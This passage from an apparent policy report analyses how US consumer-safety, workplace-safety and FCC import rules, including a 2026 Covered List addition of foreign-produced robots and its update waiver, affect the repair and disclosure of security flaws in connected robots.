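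There seems to be no public record of a hazard report about Yarbo's mower or any of the other hacked robots. The companies may still have filed them, since the law generally keeps such reports confidential until the company agrees to a remedy or the commission takes formal action. A company would have a poor case for treating a flaw that lets a stranger steer its mower as a security problem and not a product hazard. When the commission asked for evidence on connected products in 2018, it left out privacy and data security because its concern was physical injury.

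The commission can warn the public, negotiate a recall or, after a hearing, order one. A recall doesn't always require owners to send the product back. In 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave of the hand could stop them from sounding in a fire. Nest fixed them with an automatic update that switched the feature off. A mower recall could work the same way, with a notice that owners should keep the machine offline until the update was ready.

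People can also report dangerous products through SaferProducts.gov, the commission's public database. The commission normally sends an eligible report to the manufacturer within five business days and publishes it ten business days after that. A finder who used the database would effectively set a disclosure deadline of about three weeks, which is shorter than any of the coordinators' standard periods. A finder could reasonably use it to warn that strangers may be able to start the mower, but it would be a bad place to publish details of the attack.

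### Robots at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most private workplaces, directly or through state agencies. Employers must protect workers from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. They must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours.

OSHA regulates employers, so it can fine a factory for letting people work beside an unsafe robot arm but can't make the arm's manufacturer write a patch. Its standards on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance apply to robots, but they deal mainly with accidents. OSHA would get involved quickly if a hacked arm hurt a worker, but a finder's report about the same arm might not reach the agency.

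An employer who has read in a public advisory that an intruder can move a robot arm will find it hard to claim that the hazard was unrecognized, though the advisory may not have been intended to have that effect. A factory manager who had read only CISA's advisories on Universal Robots, which don't mention movement, could still plausibly say that nobody had warned of an injury.

### The import restriction of July 2026

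Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and cannot authorize anything on it. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

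The FCC acted on a formal determination that a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it the day before, and did not examine any robots itself. In its accompanying fact sheet, the FCC (2026) explains that it must carry out such determinations and cannot change the list on its own.

A robot is covered if it moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC later extended its guidance to automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along fixed routes in warehouses and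 may be covered even though they don't choose their own path.

The main exclusions are road vehicles with network connections, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots fixed in one place. Applied to the robots in the earlier cases, the definition gives these results:

| Robot | Would a new foreign-produced model be covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs | Yes | They walk, sense their surroundings and connect to networks |
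| Yarbo's mower | Yes | The FCC has confirmed that robot mowers can be covered |
| Aethon's TUG | Probably | It moves and is probably not a medical device |
| Universal Robots' arms | No | They are fixed in place |
| A surgical robot | No | It is a medical device |

The definition is a poor guide to which robots could injure people, because it excludes the fixed arm, which can fracture a skull, and covers a robot vacuum, which is unlikely to do worse than trip someone. An integrator who mounted the arm on a new wheeled base might also create a covered robot, although the arm would be no more dangerous to someone within its reach.

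"Foreign-produced" includes many robots from friendly countries and some assembled in America. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot avoids the label only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Neither the manufacturer's nationality nor the security of the software matters, so a new four-legged robot built in Switzerland is covered, while an American-built robot with enough domestic parts is not, even if every unit has the same password.

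### The disclosed flaws behind the restriction

In the passages the FCC quotes, the agencies warn that attackers could manipulate a robot's "physical operation" or "remotely commandeer" it, but they place more emphasis on spying, dependence on foreign suppliers and danger to critical infrastructure. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) identifies three security findings that the agencies cited as evidence. Two concerned walking robots: a suspected backdoor reported in 2025 and the Bluetooth attack that Makris and Finisterre published that September.

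The third was a flaw found in early 2026 that left thousands of household robots accessible to strangers. The agencies didn't name the product, but the date and details match those of a flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuum. According to Fortune (2026), the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his Romo with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of the homes they cleaned.

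Azdoufal took the problem to The Verge, and a DJI spokesperson told the site that the company had fixed it the week before. According to Malwarebytes, about thirty minutes later Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots were still reporting in live, including the journalist's own review unit. This live access disproved DJI's statement more clearly than a test on one vacuum would have.

K&L Gates writes that the robots were in American homes, but Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* puts them in 24 countries, so presumably far fewer than 7,000 were in the United States. The main danger was to privacy, and the central fault was on DJI's servers, where one repair could protect every vacuum. The incident is an odd example to cite for a rule based on where a company builds its hardware.

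The agencies also claimed that some foreign jurisdictions forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. If they meant China's 2021 rules, the claim is overstated, because those rules require manufacturers to help users take precautions. The two-day reporting rule would have been a better argument.

### Which repairs the waiver allows

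The listing could have stopped security patches for robots that Americans already owned. Under rules in force since December 2025, companies can't make even minor changes to authorized equipment once it is on the Covered List. The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the day of the listing. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows robots authorized before the listing to receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, at least until 1 January 2029.

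The effect on a repair depends on what the manufacturer has to change:

| Change | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|
| Its own servers | Probably no FCC permission, because the robot itself stays the same |
| Firmware, without worsening the performance it reported to the FCC (Class I) | Generally no filing while the waiver lasts |
| Firmware, with worse reported performance that still meets the rules (Class II) | Test results and the FCC's acceptance while the waiver lasts |
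| Hardware in an existing model | A separate waiver |
| A new foreign-produced model | An exemption from the Department of War |

Most of the fixes in the earlier cases would fall in the first two rows. A patch that stops a robot from running commands hidden in its Wi-Fi settings shouldn't affect its radio signal. A change to how the radio transmits could need the FCC's acceptance first, and a finder should allow for that when setting a disclosure deadline.

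The hardware rule is more worrying for physical safety. Suppose a mower's red stop button only sends a message to the mower's software, and the manufacturer wants to wire it directly to the motors. Cooley (2026) advises that companies may be able to petition for permission to change hardware, as some router makers have done with success. But the change should not improve the device's performance or capability, or alter its functionality. A stop button that an attacker can't override is arguably an improvement in capability, so the best repair might be the hardest to get approved. The FCC could solve this by saying it will allow hardware changes made only to prevent injury.

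The waiver's expiry date could also block safety patches. A company can sell an approved mower in 2028, and the owner may expect to use it for ten years. If the waiver lapsed and a finder reported a dangerous flaw in January 2029, the manufacturer might have a patch ready that it couldn't lawfully release for that mower. A disclosure deadline would then put pressure on a company that had already written the patch. The FCC will probably extend the waiver, since it extended similar ones for drones and routers in May 2026, but owners can't count on that when they buy.

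### Whether the restriction protects people near existing robots

The restriction does very little to protect people who already live or work near a covered robot. Owners can keep using their machines, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved before 28 July. The restriction doesn't affect sales to federal agencies either. The listing doesn't require anyone to repair known flaws, warn owners or remove dangerous parts such as blades.

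The 2026 import restriction may reduce the danger over time by limiting how many new foreign robots enter the country. That would help if their American replacements were more secure, but the rule includes no test of whether they are. Shared passwords and missing ownership checks are common mistakes that American manufacturers could make as easily as foreign ones.

The restriction could keep less secure designs on sale for longer. A manufacturer may continue selling an approved robot with a weak emergency stop, but it needs an exemption to sell a successor with a properly wired one. If the old model is still profitable, the company has little reason to seek the exemption.

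A recall would do more for these people because it addresses the flaw itself. Fiat Chrysler had to offer a repair for the affected vehicles and could still sell Jeeps afterwards. Under the 2026 import restriction, a Chinese mower maker that repaired every flaw in its products still could not sell a new model in the United States without an exemption.

### Whether manufacturers will cooperate with finders

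Manufacturers can apply for that exemption, called a Conditional Approval, until 1 January 2028. Sidley reports that applicants must disclose where the robot's design and onboard software come from, and set out planned investment and hiring in the United States. The Decoder reports that The Verge found no security questions in the process. K&L Gates is more hopeful that security will count, and suggests that officials may be sceptical of a company's assurances because of the incidents they cited. Even if K&L Gates is right, a manufacturer can't know how much it would help its application to respond promptly to people who report vulnerabilities.

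The restriction may also make companies more defensive. Researchers' public findings became evidence for excluding a whole class of products, including some from companies that had nothing to do with the flaws. A manufacturer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a frank advisory might be cited in the next government determination. They might then advise the company to fix flaws silently, or to insist on agreements that stop researchers from publishing.

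The effect may be limited, because companies want to keep selling their approved models and European law will require them to have disclosure policies from December 2027. Unitree, for example, still paid Laflamme nine days after the listing.

People who look for vulnerabilities may also have more trouble getting new robots. The FCC has proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign-produced robots for research and development without authorization, down from 4,000, according to K&L Gates. Forty is plenty for one security laboratory, but if few new models reach American shops, independent researchers will have fewer chances to buy them and test them at home, as Azdoufal did with his vacuum.

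The Department of War could improve the incentives without changing the listing by requiring each exemption applicant to have a working security contact, set a date after which people who find flaws may publish them, and promise to warn owners within 30 days if a flaw could injure someone. Intel already received an exemption for foreign-made factory robots in October, as TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports. These conditions would not cover robots already in use unless the department also made applicants apply them to their older models.
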